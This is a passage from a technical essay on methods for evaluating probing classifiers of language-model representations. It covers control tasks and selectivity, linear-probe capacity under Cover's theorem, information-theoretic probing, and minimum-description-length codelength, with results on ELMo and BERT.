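These findings are a reason not to accept a library's default settings automatically, but they don't show that ten hidden units is right for every task or model. Hewitt and Liang needed about 50 to keep accuracy high on dependency edges, and all these results come from one model.

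### What kinds of mistakes the probes made

Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLP probes with one hidden layer, and compared their part-of-speech tagging errors. The MLPs' largest advantage was in telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the annotators had labelled "rental" an adjective but the linear probes tended to label it a noun.

The linear probes were better at labelling singular proper nouns. The MLPs often labelled names ending in "s", such as "Environmental Systems Co." and "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLPs had combined separate signs that a word was a proper noun and that it was plural, and so had put it in the wrong category. If so, the combination was made by the probe rather than by ELMo. Hewitt and Liang did not test whether ELMo's vectors contain the two signs separately.

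### How selectivity changed a comparison of layers

Researchers had repeatedly found that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang confirmed this, but found that probes on the second layer were more selective. They also tested an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's context-free word vectors as input.

| Vectors | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
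|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, the first layer's accuracy was 0.6 points higher and its selectivity 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer is more accurate because it is closer to the input, where a probe can more easily identify the word. In his essay, Hewitt wrote that the result "merely reopens the question" rather than confirming this explanation.

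The MLP scores would be especially misleading on their own, because they put the second layer 0.1 points below an untrained network, as if training had contributed nothing. The control task shows that a probe can memorise words much more easily from the untrained network's vectors, so its high score on them may come from memorisation.

The reversal did not hold for the bilinear probe on dependency edges, where selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second. Hewitt and Liang, however, wrote that it held for all probes on both tasks.

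Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) addressed the question more directly in *Conditional probing*. They gave a linear probe both ELMo's context-free word vector and the vector from a later layer, then subtracted the performance of a probe that had only the context-free vector. The difference measures what the later layer adds to the word itself. On a set of 17 parts of speech, the first layer led by 0.04 bits of usable information in an ordinary comparison and by 0.02 bits with the new method. Easier access to word identity therefore seems to have accounted for about half of the first layer's advantage.

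### Untrained encoders and small training sets

A year before control tasks were introduced, Zhang and Bowman found another way to expose memorisation. They compared recurrent networks trained on tasks such as translation and language modelling with untrained networks with random weights. Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They trained it on all the labelled sentences, then on 10% and 1% of them (about 400 sentences). The table shows part-of-speech accuracy for the lookup table, the better of two untrained networks, and the language model with the most training data, using each network's best recurrent layer.

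| Share of labelled data | Lookup table | Untrained network | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the data, the trained network scored only about three points higher than the untrained one. With 1% of the data, the gap was 20 points, and the untrained network did worse than the lookup table. The gap also grew, from about 8 points to 22, on a harder task with 1,327 labels that describe how each word combines with its neighbours.

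Zhang and Bowman's explanation was that an untrained network mixes neighbouring words into each vector in a way that leaves those words identifiable. With enough labelled sentences, the probe can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of positions away, choosing from about 1,000 words. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any of the trained ones.

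This is good evidence that the trained networks had learned some syntax. Probes could recover less about the neighbouring words from them than from the untrained networks, but still tagged words better with far fewer examples. This may also help explain why untrained encoders did so well in Conneau and colleagues' benchmark, which has 100,000 training sentences for each task.

### Linear probes memorise too

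A linear probe scored 71.2% on Hewitt and Liang's control task, so replacing an MLP with a linear probe reduces memorisation but doesn't prevent it. A result in geometry shows when a linear probe can fit any set of labels.

Take N points in d dimensions and give each one of two labels. There are 2^N ways to do this. A linear probe can fit a labelling perfectly if a flat boundary separates the two classes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings for which such a boundary exists, building on earlier proofs. If the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line, the number is

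2[C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Orhan (2014) derives the formula in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a tiny shift of that boundary can put the point on either side. Forcing a boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of these cases equals the count for the old points in d − 1 dimensions. The new count is therefore the old count in d dimensions plus the old count in d − 1 dimensions, and applying this rule repeatedly produces the formula.

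Three points in a plane have eight labellings, and all eight are separable. With four points, the formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

When N is no greater than d + 1, the sum includes every possible term and equals 2^N. A linear probe on BERT-base's 768 dimensions can therefore fit any two-way labelling of up to 769 points in general position. With more points, the chance that it can fit a random labelling equals the chance of getting at most 768 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This chance is above 99.9% for 1,400 points, exactly one half for 1,538, and below 0.01% for 1,700.

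Many probing datasets are smaller than this. The first idiom study trained on 880 sentences at a time, and the later topic study trained on about 410 when it used five topics. If the sentence vectors are in general position, a linear probe could fit any labelling of the 410 sentences and would almost certainly fit a random labelling of the 880. A perfect training score in either study would therefore not be evidence about BERT, even with a linear probe, the simplest in common use.

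A linear classifier can fit its training data and still predict new data poorly. Cover also showed that if there are no more training points than dimensions, the classification of a new point is always ambiguous. Some linear boundaries that fit the training labels perfectly put the point in one class, and others put it in the other. Which boundary the classifier learns depends on the training algorithm and any penalty on the weights. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, warn that with fewer than about 2d examples in d dimensions, a linear classifier will probably fit the training labels even if the true rule is not linear, and may then generalise poorly. For BERT-base, 2d is about 1,500 examples.

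The theorem assumes random labels, but real classes often form clusters that are much easier to learn. Linear probes can therefore work well on small datasets, often better than MLPs. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared the two on 300 examples at a time in 72 settings across six language models. The MLP's AUC was typically 0.015 lower than the linear probe's. It was higher by more than 0.005 in only four settings, three of which used BERT-base.

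The theorem also helps explain how a probe can memorise features that recur in the test set. If all the sentences with a given idiom have similar vectors, each idiom acts roughly like a single point. The topic study has only 53 expressions, far fewer than 769, so even a linear probe has enough capacity to memorise which of them are usually idiomatic. Each expression occurs about 48 times on average, so the probe can often use what it has memorised.

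### Random vectors and random labels

A control task could measure this kind of memorisation. It would keep BERT's real vectors but randomly label each of the 53 expressions "idiomatic" or "literal", using the same label for all of an expression's sentences. A probe could then do well on held-out sentences only by recognising the expression and remembering its label. With so few expressions, the score would depend heavily on the particular random labels, so a researcher would have to repeat the assignment many times.

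The idiom studies instead used a baseline of random vectors, with a vector drawn independently for each sentence. A probe of any size has an expected AUC of 0.5 on these vectors, because its scores for idiomatic and literal sentences have the same distribution.

The baseline therefore can't show whether a probe exploits resemblances between real vectors, such as those of sentences with the same expression or topic. Zhang and Bowman could detect memorisation with random vectors because they gave every occurrence of a word the same vector.

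Independent random vectors are still useful for checking the experiment, because a score well above 0.5 would reveal a mistake, such as test sentences included in the training set. Klubička and colleagues accurately described this baseline as giving the probe access only to the class distributions.

Random labels can fail in the same way if they aren't assigned according to a feature that recurs. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the control task assigned each multiple-choice question a random answer from A to D. If each question occurs only once, a probe of any capacity can't predict its random answer from the other questions, and would score about 25% on held-out questions. The probe's "selectivity" would then be its accuracy above chance on the real task.

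*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that MLP probes on BERT-base and a newer model scored much lower on randomly sampled labels than on real ones in all five of its tasks. The gap is evidence of selectivity if each word kept the same random label throughout, but if every example had its own random label, the low scores were inevitable.

### Objections to selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures only a probe's ability to memorise labels for word types. A probe could also exploit pairs of neighbouring words, the topic of a sentence or a token's position. Researchers can adapt the control to whichever feature concerns them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal vectors from a model's written reasoning would help it reach an answer when inserted back into the model. Vectors from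 earlier positions succeeded more often, so one control gave every position its own random label. A stricter control shuffled the real labels within each position, which preserved that position's success rate. All 50 main probes had a higher AUC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

Another remedy is to keep the feature that a probe could memorise from recurring in the test set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested whether language models encode the characters in a word, using different words for training and testing, so memorising the training words would not help the probe. Klubička and colleagues similarly tested their idiom probe on expressions whose verbs had not occurred in training. Their AUC of 0.84 is therefore less likely to reflect this kind of memorisation than the scores from random splits in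 the other idiom studies.

Selectivity can also be low when the probe is good, because some properties depend almost entirely on the word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed newer language models for a word's inflection, such as its tense or number, and for its lexeme, the dictionary form that "run" and "ran" share. In the last layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a linear probe on German words had a selectivity of 0.60 for inflection but only 0.07 for the lexeme. We would expect low selectivity for the lexeme even if the model encoded lexemes perfectly, because learning a word's lexeme itself means linking the word to a label.

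The same study suggests that the gap between simple and complex probes is sometimes smaller than it was on ELMo. In the last layer of that Qwen model, an MLP's selectivity for inflection was also 0.60. Halfway through the model, it was 0.46 for the MLP and 0.58 for the linear probe.

Selectivity can also rise without any improvement in how a representation encodes the property. A layer that discards word identity makes the control task harder, which increases selectivity if accuracy on the real task stays the same. The higher selectivity of ELMo's second layer may partly reflect a loss of information about word identity. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on the same vectors than for comparing layers or models.

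Some researchers reject the distinction between learning a task and reading it from a representation. Others would rather account for a probe's complexity in bits than compare its performance on the real task with its performance on a random one. Hewitt and Liang allowed that a researcher might choose an MLP to extract nonlinear features, provided that its settings favour selectivity.

Their example was dependency edges. After tuning for selectivity, only the MLP with two hidden layers was more accurate than the bilinear probe, scoring 92.8% (with a selectivity of 3.0) against 91.0%. They took the higher accuracy of MLPs as a sign that some information about syntax is not available to a bilinear probe. However, the MLP with one hidden layer and weight decay scored 90.5% and was also less selective than the bilinear probe.

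## The case for the most accurate probe

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe scores well because the representation encodes a property or because the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, called this a false dichotomy. They argued that researchers measuring how much information a representation carries should use the best-performing probe available, however complex. Their argument depends on a precise definition of "how much information".

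### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a property T measures our uncertainty about its value. If T takes the value t with probability p(t), its entropy in bits is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

If half the sentences are idiomatic and half literal, the entropy is 1 bit. If 90% are idiomatic, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because guessing "idiomatic" is usually right.

The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the representation R. Mutual information is the reduction:

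I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Suppose that half of all sentences are idiomatic and that sentence vectors fall into two equally common groups. In one group 90% of the sentences are idiomatic, and in the other 10% are. Before seeing the vector, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a sentence is idiomatic. Afterwards we have 0.47 bits, whichever group the vector is in, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

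### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

Nobody knows the true probabilities p(t | r) for BERT's vectors, so H(T | R) can't be computed directly. A probe estimates these probabilities as q(t | r). Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over new examples, where t is the correct label. This average is high when the probe gives correct labels low probabilities. Researchers usually train probes to minimise cross-entropy.

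Multiplying and dividing by p inside the logarithm splits the cross-entropy into two parts:

−E[log₂ q(T | R)] = H(T | R) + E[log₂ (p(T | R) / q(T | R))].

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It can't be negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for any x above zero, the expected value of ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which is at most zero because the probabilities in q sum to 1. The divergence is the negative of that expected value, converted to bits.

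A probe's expected cross-entropy on new data is therefore never below H(T | R), which gives

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy.

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound.

In the example above, a probe that is 90% confident in the more likely label matches the true probabilities and recovers all 0.53 bits. A probe that is 80% confident recovers 0.48 bits, and one that is 99% confident recovers 0.32. All three label 90% of sentences correctly, so accuracy alone can't identify the "best" probe in this argument, which is the one with the lowest cross-entropy.

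The bound holds only for new data, because a probe can memorise its training labels. Pimentel and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose probes and a separate test set to estimate the cross-entropy.

Limiting a probe's capacity rules out some candidates for q. The best remaining candidate cannot be closer to the true probabilities than the best overall, so the limit can loosen the bound but not tighten it. This is why Pimentel and colleagues saw no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the property. A probe can predict T from R on new data only to the extent that R carries information about T.

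Pimentel and colleagues also objected to penalising memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising a lot, including its words. Hewitt and Liang had found that MLPs mistook names ending in "s" for plurals. Pimentel and colleagues replied that less accurate probes would mislead researchers more often, but this reply is weak here because the two probes were almost equally accurate.

Later work on speech supports the main argument. In *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) used the layers of a speech model to predict which of 76 words a recording contained. Their estimates of mutual information were lowest with a linear probe, higher with an MLP of 1,000 hidden units, and highest when they used the model's remaining layers as the probe and fine-tuned them. The linear probe's estimate peaked in the middle layers,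 although the true mutual information can't rise from one layer to the next. A researcher who trusted that estimate would wrongly conclude that the middle layers had gained information about the words.

### Why a perfect probe would reveal nothing about BERT

The rule that information can't rise from layer to layer is an instance of the data-processing inequality. For any function f,

I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X).

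BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S, so they can't hold more information about a property than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle also work back from the vectors to the sentence. The inequality then applies in the other direction too:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S).

BERT's vectors must contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, and no experiment is needed to establish this. Pimentel and colleagues therefore accepted that, by their own definition, searching for syntax in these vectors makes no sense. A perfect probe would measure how well a sentence determines its words' parts of speech, which is a fact about the language.

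The result depends on the assumption that every vector is unique. Pimentel and colleagues argued that two identical vectors are vanishingly unlikely, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Their argument makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because BERT doesn't produce its vectors at random.

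Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a similar property for decoder-only models such as GPT-2, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. If the initial weights are random, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token, before training and after any finite number of training steps. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. They reconstructed 20-token prompts without error, using the vectors at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

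Their proof doesn't cover BERT, whose vectors depend on the words on both sides of each token. But it does cover untrained models, and if random weights preserve the whole prompt, mutual information can't distinguish a model that has learned syntax from one that has learned nothing.

A related method tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm by changing its internal vectors and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if researchers may use any nonlinear map between the vectors and the algorithm. In one of their experiments, even randomly initialised language models matched the algorithm perfectly. Pimentel also co-authored this study, and had now found the same difficulty in two methods.

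### Control functions and the gain

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline. Instead of randomising the labels, as a control task does, they replaced the vector with one that contains less information. They called the replacement rule a control function, c. Theirs identified the word behind a BERT vector and looked up a fixed vector for that word, thereby discarding the context. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

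gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

The true gain measures how much information the context adds to the word itself, and it is never negative, by the data-processing inequality. To estimate it, Pimentel and colleagues trained one probe on the BERT vectors and another on the fixed vectors, then subtracted the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's.

The researchers ran multilingual BERT on annotated text in 11 languages. The two tasks were to predict a word's part of speech and the type of grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. The probes were MLPs with ReLU units in which each hidden layer was half as wide as the one before. For every estimate, they trained 50 probes with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout, and kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy.

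The table gives results, in bits, for six of the languages. The fixed vectors come from fastText, which, like GloVe, ignores context. The "left" columns show the estimated uncertainty that remains once the vector is known.

| Language | Part of speech: left with fastText | Left with BERT | Gain | Relation: left with fastText | Left with BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
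| Korean | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Urdu | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Finnish | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Tamil | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.11 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.06 |
| Turkish | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

The estimated gain for parts of speech was positive in only five of the 11 languages. The gain for grammatical relations was positive in all 11 and highest in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at most 12% more information about syntax than a simple baseline, and that part-of-speech tagging isn't a very informative probing task.

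The 12% is the English gain of 0.55 bits divided by the total entropy of the labels, 4.48 bits. Dividing by the total makes the gain look small, because the word alone already removes most of the uncertainty. BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left. For English parts of speech, accuracy rose from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors. The percentages are therefore weak evidence that context adds little.

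The negative gains are a more basic problem, since a true gain can't be negative. Pimentel and colleagues attributed them to the difficulty of training with limited data. In Turkish, for instance, the best BERT probe must have been further from the true probabilities than the best fastText probe. Even the best of 50 probes was too far from the optimum for the difference between two cross-entropies to estimate the gain reliably.

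### When a positive gain is misleading

Positive gains can be wrong for the same reason. Each probe gives a lower bound on one quantity of information, but subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a lower bound on the difference. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and Petersson (2026), in *InfoTaxa*, made this point about comparing image and DNA vectors for identifying insects. They used a shallow MLP as their main probe and treated its results as lower bounds, not exact amounts of information.

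In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which a linear probe shows a false gain even with unlimited data. A number O is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an event has a 73% chance when O is −1 or 1 and a 50% chance when O is 0. A linear probe can't use O to predict the event, because the event is equally likely at −1 and 1. Adding O² as a second input lowers the probe's cross-entropy by about 0.04 bits, although O² contains no information that O lacks. A sufficiently flexible probe would not benefit from the second input.

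Their experiments exposed a different fault in flexible probes, which can show a gain where none exists. They tested whether certain internal signals of an image classifier help predict its mistakes better than its outputs alone do. To measure false gains, they generated artificial labels from the outputs alone, so that the internal signals could add nothing. An MLP with one hidden layer of 64 units still showed a gain in 308 of 600 tests that used only the classifier's confidence as the output, while a linear probe showed none.

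The false gains came from how Liang and colleagues chose when to stop training. Their MLP was scikit-learn's MLPClassifier, the same class that the idiom studies used, with early stopping turned on. This option keeps the version of the probe with the highest validation accuracy. It tended to stop the probe without the extra signals too soon, which made the other probe look better. When Liang and colleagues instead took the version with the lowest validation cross-entropy from the same training runs, false gains fell from 50 out of 120 to none. However, the corrected comparison was not very sensitive. In two settings with a small real signal, it missed the signal in all 40 trials.

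### The reply from Zhu and Rudzicz

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction using Pimentel and colleagues' own mathematics. They rearranged the equation for cross-entropy as

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL.

A probe can have a low cross-entropy because the representation is rich (high mutual information) or because the probe has learned the task well (low KL divergence). If probes on two layers have cross-entropies of 0.3 and 0.4 bits, the first layer may contain more information, or its probe may have come closer to the true probabilities.

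This is a sound objection to comparing representations by their probes' scores. It doesn't undermine Pimentel and colleagues' rule for choosing between probes on the same representation, because H(T) and I(T; R) are then fixed, and a lower cross-entropy always means a lower divergence and a tighter bound. It also doesn't fully capture Hewitt and Liang's worry about memorisation. A probe that memorises each word's usual part of speech and recognises the word in new sentences is using information that the vectors contain.

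Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent as criteria for choosing a probe. Let KL be the probe's divergence on the real task and KL_c its divergence on the control. The true gain differs from the estimated gain by

KL − KL_c.

If one measures selectivity by cross-entropy instead of accuracy, it differs from the mutual information by

KL − KL_c + constant.

Both errors have the same form and are small if the probe fits the real task and the control about equally well. Nobody can calculate either divergence, because both depend on the unknown true probabilities.

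The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's control task they are not, because each word has a fixed label and the vectors help identify the word. This dependence changes only the constant for probes on a single representation, but the constant can differ between representations.

To test the equivalence, Zhu and Rudzicz trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, using more than 10,000 combinations of settings. They reported that the two criteria "highly agree", but their figures don't support this. The rank correlation between selectivity and gain, which would be 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They considered these values good because they were on par with the correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy versions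 of the same criterion, but those were also very low, between 0.06 and 0.18.

The two criteria led to more similar general advice. On both, a small amount of weight decay helped, and smaller probes tended to do better, though not the smallest. Probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better on both criteria than linear probes or larger MLPs. This is some of the most direct support for using a small hidden layer on BERT vectors, although it concerns only one property and one model.

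Pimentel and colleagues chose each probe by its own cross-entropy, not by gain. Choosing by gain would, like selectivity, reward a probe for doing badly on the control, and they had rejected rewarding probes for that.

### When the probe has limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, acknowledged that the earlier analysis applied only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, where a probe could learn any task from the raw text and nobody would need BERT. They therefore proposed measuring how much information a probe can extract after training on a particular set of N labelled examples, d_N.

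They treated the probe as a Bayesian agent, which starts with prior beliefs and updates them as it sees examples. Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, is

H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N).

Both terms are cross-entropies, calculated from the agent's predictions and the true frequencies of the labels. The agent predicts without the representation in the first term and with it in the second.

This quantity can be negative. Suppose that X and Y are unrelated fair coin tosses, but the agent believes that they match two thirds of the time. Before seeing Y, it gives each outcome of X a probability of one half, and its cross-entropy is 1 bit. After seeing Y, it is overconfident that X matches, and its cross-entropy rises to 1.085 bits, so the quantity is −0.085 bits.

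The data-processing inequality no longer applies either. In another of their examples, a prediction depends on how far a number is from its average, but the agent doesn't know the average. Subtracting the average first adds no information in the ordinary sense, yet the agent predicts better because it has less to learn. BERT can help a probe in the same way, by computing what the probe would otherwise have to learn from labelled examples. As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information, provided the probe can represent the true probabilities.

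Pimentel and Cotterell tested this on English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They compared BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, with fastText and with a fixed random vector for each word. They trained probes on 50 different amounts of data, from one example to the whole training set. Each probe had zero, one or two hidden layers, with 32 to 1,024 units.

In English, a probe could extract information about both tasks most easily from ALBERT. The random vectors' scores slowly approached fastText's as the data increased. The theory predicts this because both kinds of vector identify the word and nothing else. With very few examples of English grammatical relations, BERT and its relatives had negative scores, while fastText's was positive. Pimentel and Cotterell attributed this to overfitting on high-dimensional vectors.

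The experiments were less Bayesian than the theory because calculating the agent's full beliefs was impractical. The researchers instead used the single most probable set of weights, which amounts to training an ordinary probe with weight decay. In practice, the method plots an ordinary probe's performance against the amount of training data. Zhang and Bowman had already made a similar comparison with three amounts of data.

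### What this implies for the hidden layer

If the aim is to estimate mutual information, there is no reason to prefer a linear probe or to stop at one hidden layer. Pimentel and colleagues searched over probe depths and widths and judged them only by cross-entropy on held-out data. They also rejected the number of layers as a measure of how easy information is to extract, because of the universal approximation theorem.

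Their framework gives no special support to the argument from distributed information. Any reversible transformation of a vector leaves its mutual information with a property unchanged, including one that spreads information from a single dimension over all 768. Distributing the information can affect which probe extracts it most easily, but not how much there is.

The idiom studies used a single probe design and reported AUC, which doesn't directly estimate mutual information. Getting the tightest bound would have required training linear probes and MLPs of several sizes, selecting the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy, and reporting its cross-entropy on test data. With training sets as small as those in the studies, the selected probe could easily have been linear.

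## The case for reporting accuracy with its cost

Researchers who argue for simple probes and those who argue for accurate ones both set a rule about capacity before the experiment starts. Others prefer to report a probe's accuracy together with the number of labelled examples or the probe complexity needed to reach it.

### Sending labels in as few bits as possible

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the cost in bits. They imagined that Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a dataset, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe that gives the correct label a probability of q, an efficient code for that label takes −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit when q is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when q is 0.9.

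But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the bits needed to convey it also count. Otherwise, if the probe had memorised every label, the labels would take no bits to send. The codelength is the total number of bits needed to convey the labels and the probe.

The online code conveys the probe indirectly:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and its training procedure, and divide the data into blocks.
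2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe. If there are K possible labels, each takes log₂ K bits.
3. Alice and Bob each train the probe on the labels sent so far. They get identical probes because they use the same data and starting weights.
4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, at a cost of −log₂ q bits per label.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has all the labels.

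If the first block has t₁ labels, the codelength is

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ q(label),

where the sum covers every later label and each q comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. In practice nobody sends anything. A researcher trains the probe on growing shares of the data and adds up its losses on the blocks that follow. A probe that needs few examples gets a short code.

The variational code includes the probe explicitly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior, a probability distribution over the probe's weights. Training produces a second distribution over the weights, and the codelength is the KL divergence between the two plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels. Weights that don't need precise values take fewer bits to send. Voita and Titov chose a prior that also favors removing unneeded units from the probe.

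In an invented example of the online code, a linear probe and a one-hidden-layer probe predict whether each of 800 sentences is idiomatic or literal. By the last block, both are right 90% of the time.

| Labels sent | Linear: bits per label | Linear: bits | One hidden layer: bits per label | One hidden layer: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
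| Next 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.7 | 140 |
| Last 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.3 | 120 |
| All 800 | | 350 | | 450 |

The two probes reached the same final accuracy, but the one-hidden-layer probe's codelength is 100 bits longer because it learned more slowly. To estimate how much of a codelength is due to the probe, Voita and Titov subtracted the codelength of the labels under a probe trained on all the data. If both final probes average 0.3 bits per label, the labels account for 240 bits, which leaves 110 bits for the linear probe and 210 for the one-hidden-layer probe.

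### What codelength showed on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table shows accuracies in per cent and online codelengths in kilobits.

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy: real task | Accuracy: control task | Codelength: real task | Codelength: control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
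| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the context-free vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels took about 75% more bits to encode. On the first layer, accuracy differed by 5.6 points, while codelength differed more than fivefold. The variational code showed the same pattern. On the first layer, the probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real task, and 272 and 260 for the control task. Hewitt and Liang had found by trial and error that small probes were enough for parts of speech, whereas here the small size resulted from training.

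Voita and Titov then tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On the context-free vectors, the control task had higher accuracy in eight of the ten settings but a longer code in all ten. They concluded that with codelength, there is no need to search for the right settings.

That is true of the rankings, but not of all the codelengths. On the first layer, the codelengths were between 87 and 96 kilobits for the real task and between 477 and 790 for the control task. The narrowest probes had the longest codelengths on the control task, because a wide probe can memorise random labels from fewer examples. The online code therefore penalises slow learning rather than capacity itself.

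The results slightly favour one hidden layer over two. On the real task, the probe with one hidden layer had the shorter online code at every width and on every set of vectors, by 1% to 8%. Voita and Titov didn't test a linear probe, so their study can't show whether one hidden layer gives a shorter code than none.

They also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the context-free vectors. For parts of speech, a probe on the first layer scored 97.8% with the trained weights and 95.7% with the random ones, but the codelengths differed much more, at 192 and 294 kilobits. The online and variational codes usually agreed, but for coreference (judging whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the trained second layer had a shorter online code than the random one (55 kilobits against 65) and a slightly longer variational code (56.8 against 54.3).

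### Does a hidden layer justify its cost?

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, used a closely related measure, the Bayesian evidence, and did include linear probes. The evidence is the probability that a type of probe gives to all the observed labels together, averaged over its prior on the weights. It is low when the probe is too simple to fit the labels, and also when the probe is so flexible that it spreads its probability over many possible labellings. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a codelength.

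For each kind of vector, Immer and colleagues used model evidence to choose among three probes: a linear probe and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. They tested words and grammatical relations in six languages. Except on random vectors, the best probe usually had at least one hidden layer. Because model evidence penalises unnecessary flexibility, this result supports using a hidden layer more strongly than a small gain in accuracy would.

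At the sentence level, by contrast, a linear probe was best for every kind of vector on two of four English tasks. But on those tasks the evidence was little better than for random vectors, so Immer and colleagues suspected that the probes made little use of the vectors and mostly predicted the most common label. The vectors were averaged token vectors, as in the idiom studies, but if that suspicion is right, the results don't show that the information is linearly readable.

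They also found that linear probes on BERT could overfit without a strong enough penalty on their weights. They rejected the assumption that linear probes automatically measure how easy a property is to extract.

### What codelength depends on

Using codelength replaces the choice of probe capacity with other choices. The variational code and the Bayesian evidence depend on the prior, and a researcher could choose a prior that favours almost any probe. The online code has no explicit prior, but it depends on the training procedure and on how the data is split into blocks.

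The size of the first block matters particularly when researchers report compression, which is the number of bits needed to send every label without a probe, divided by the codelength. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and reached a compression of 53 on ELMo's first layer. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes a two-layer MLP first trained on 10% of the data. If the labels for that first tenth are sent without a probe, the compression can't exceed 10, however good the vectors are.

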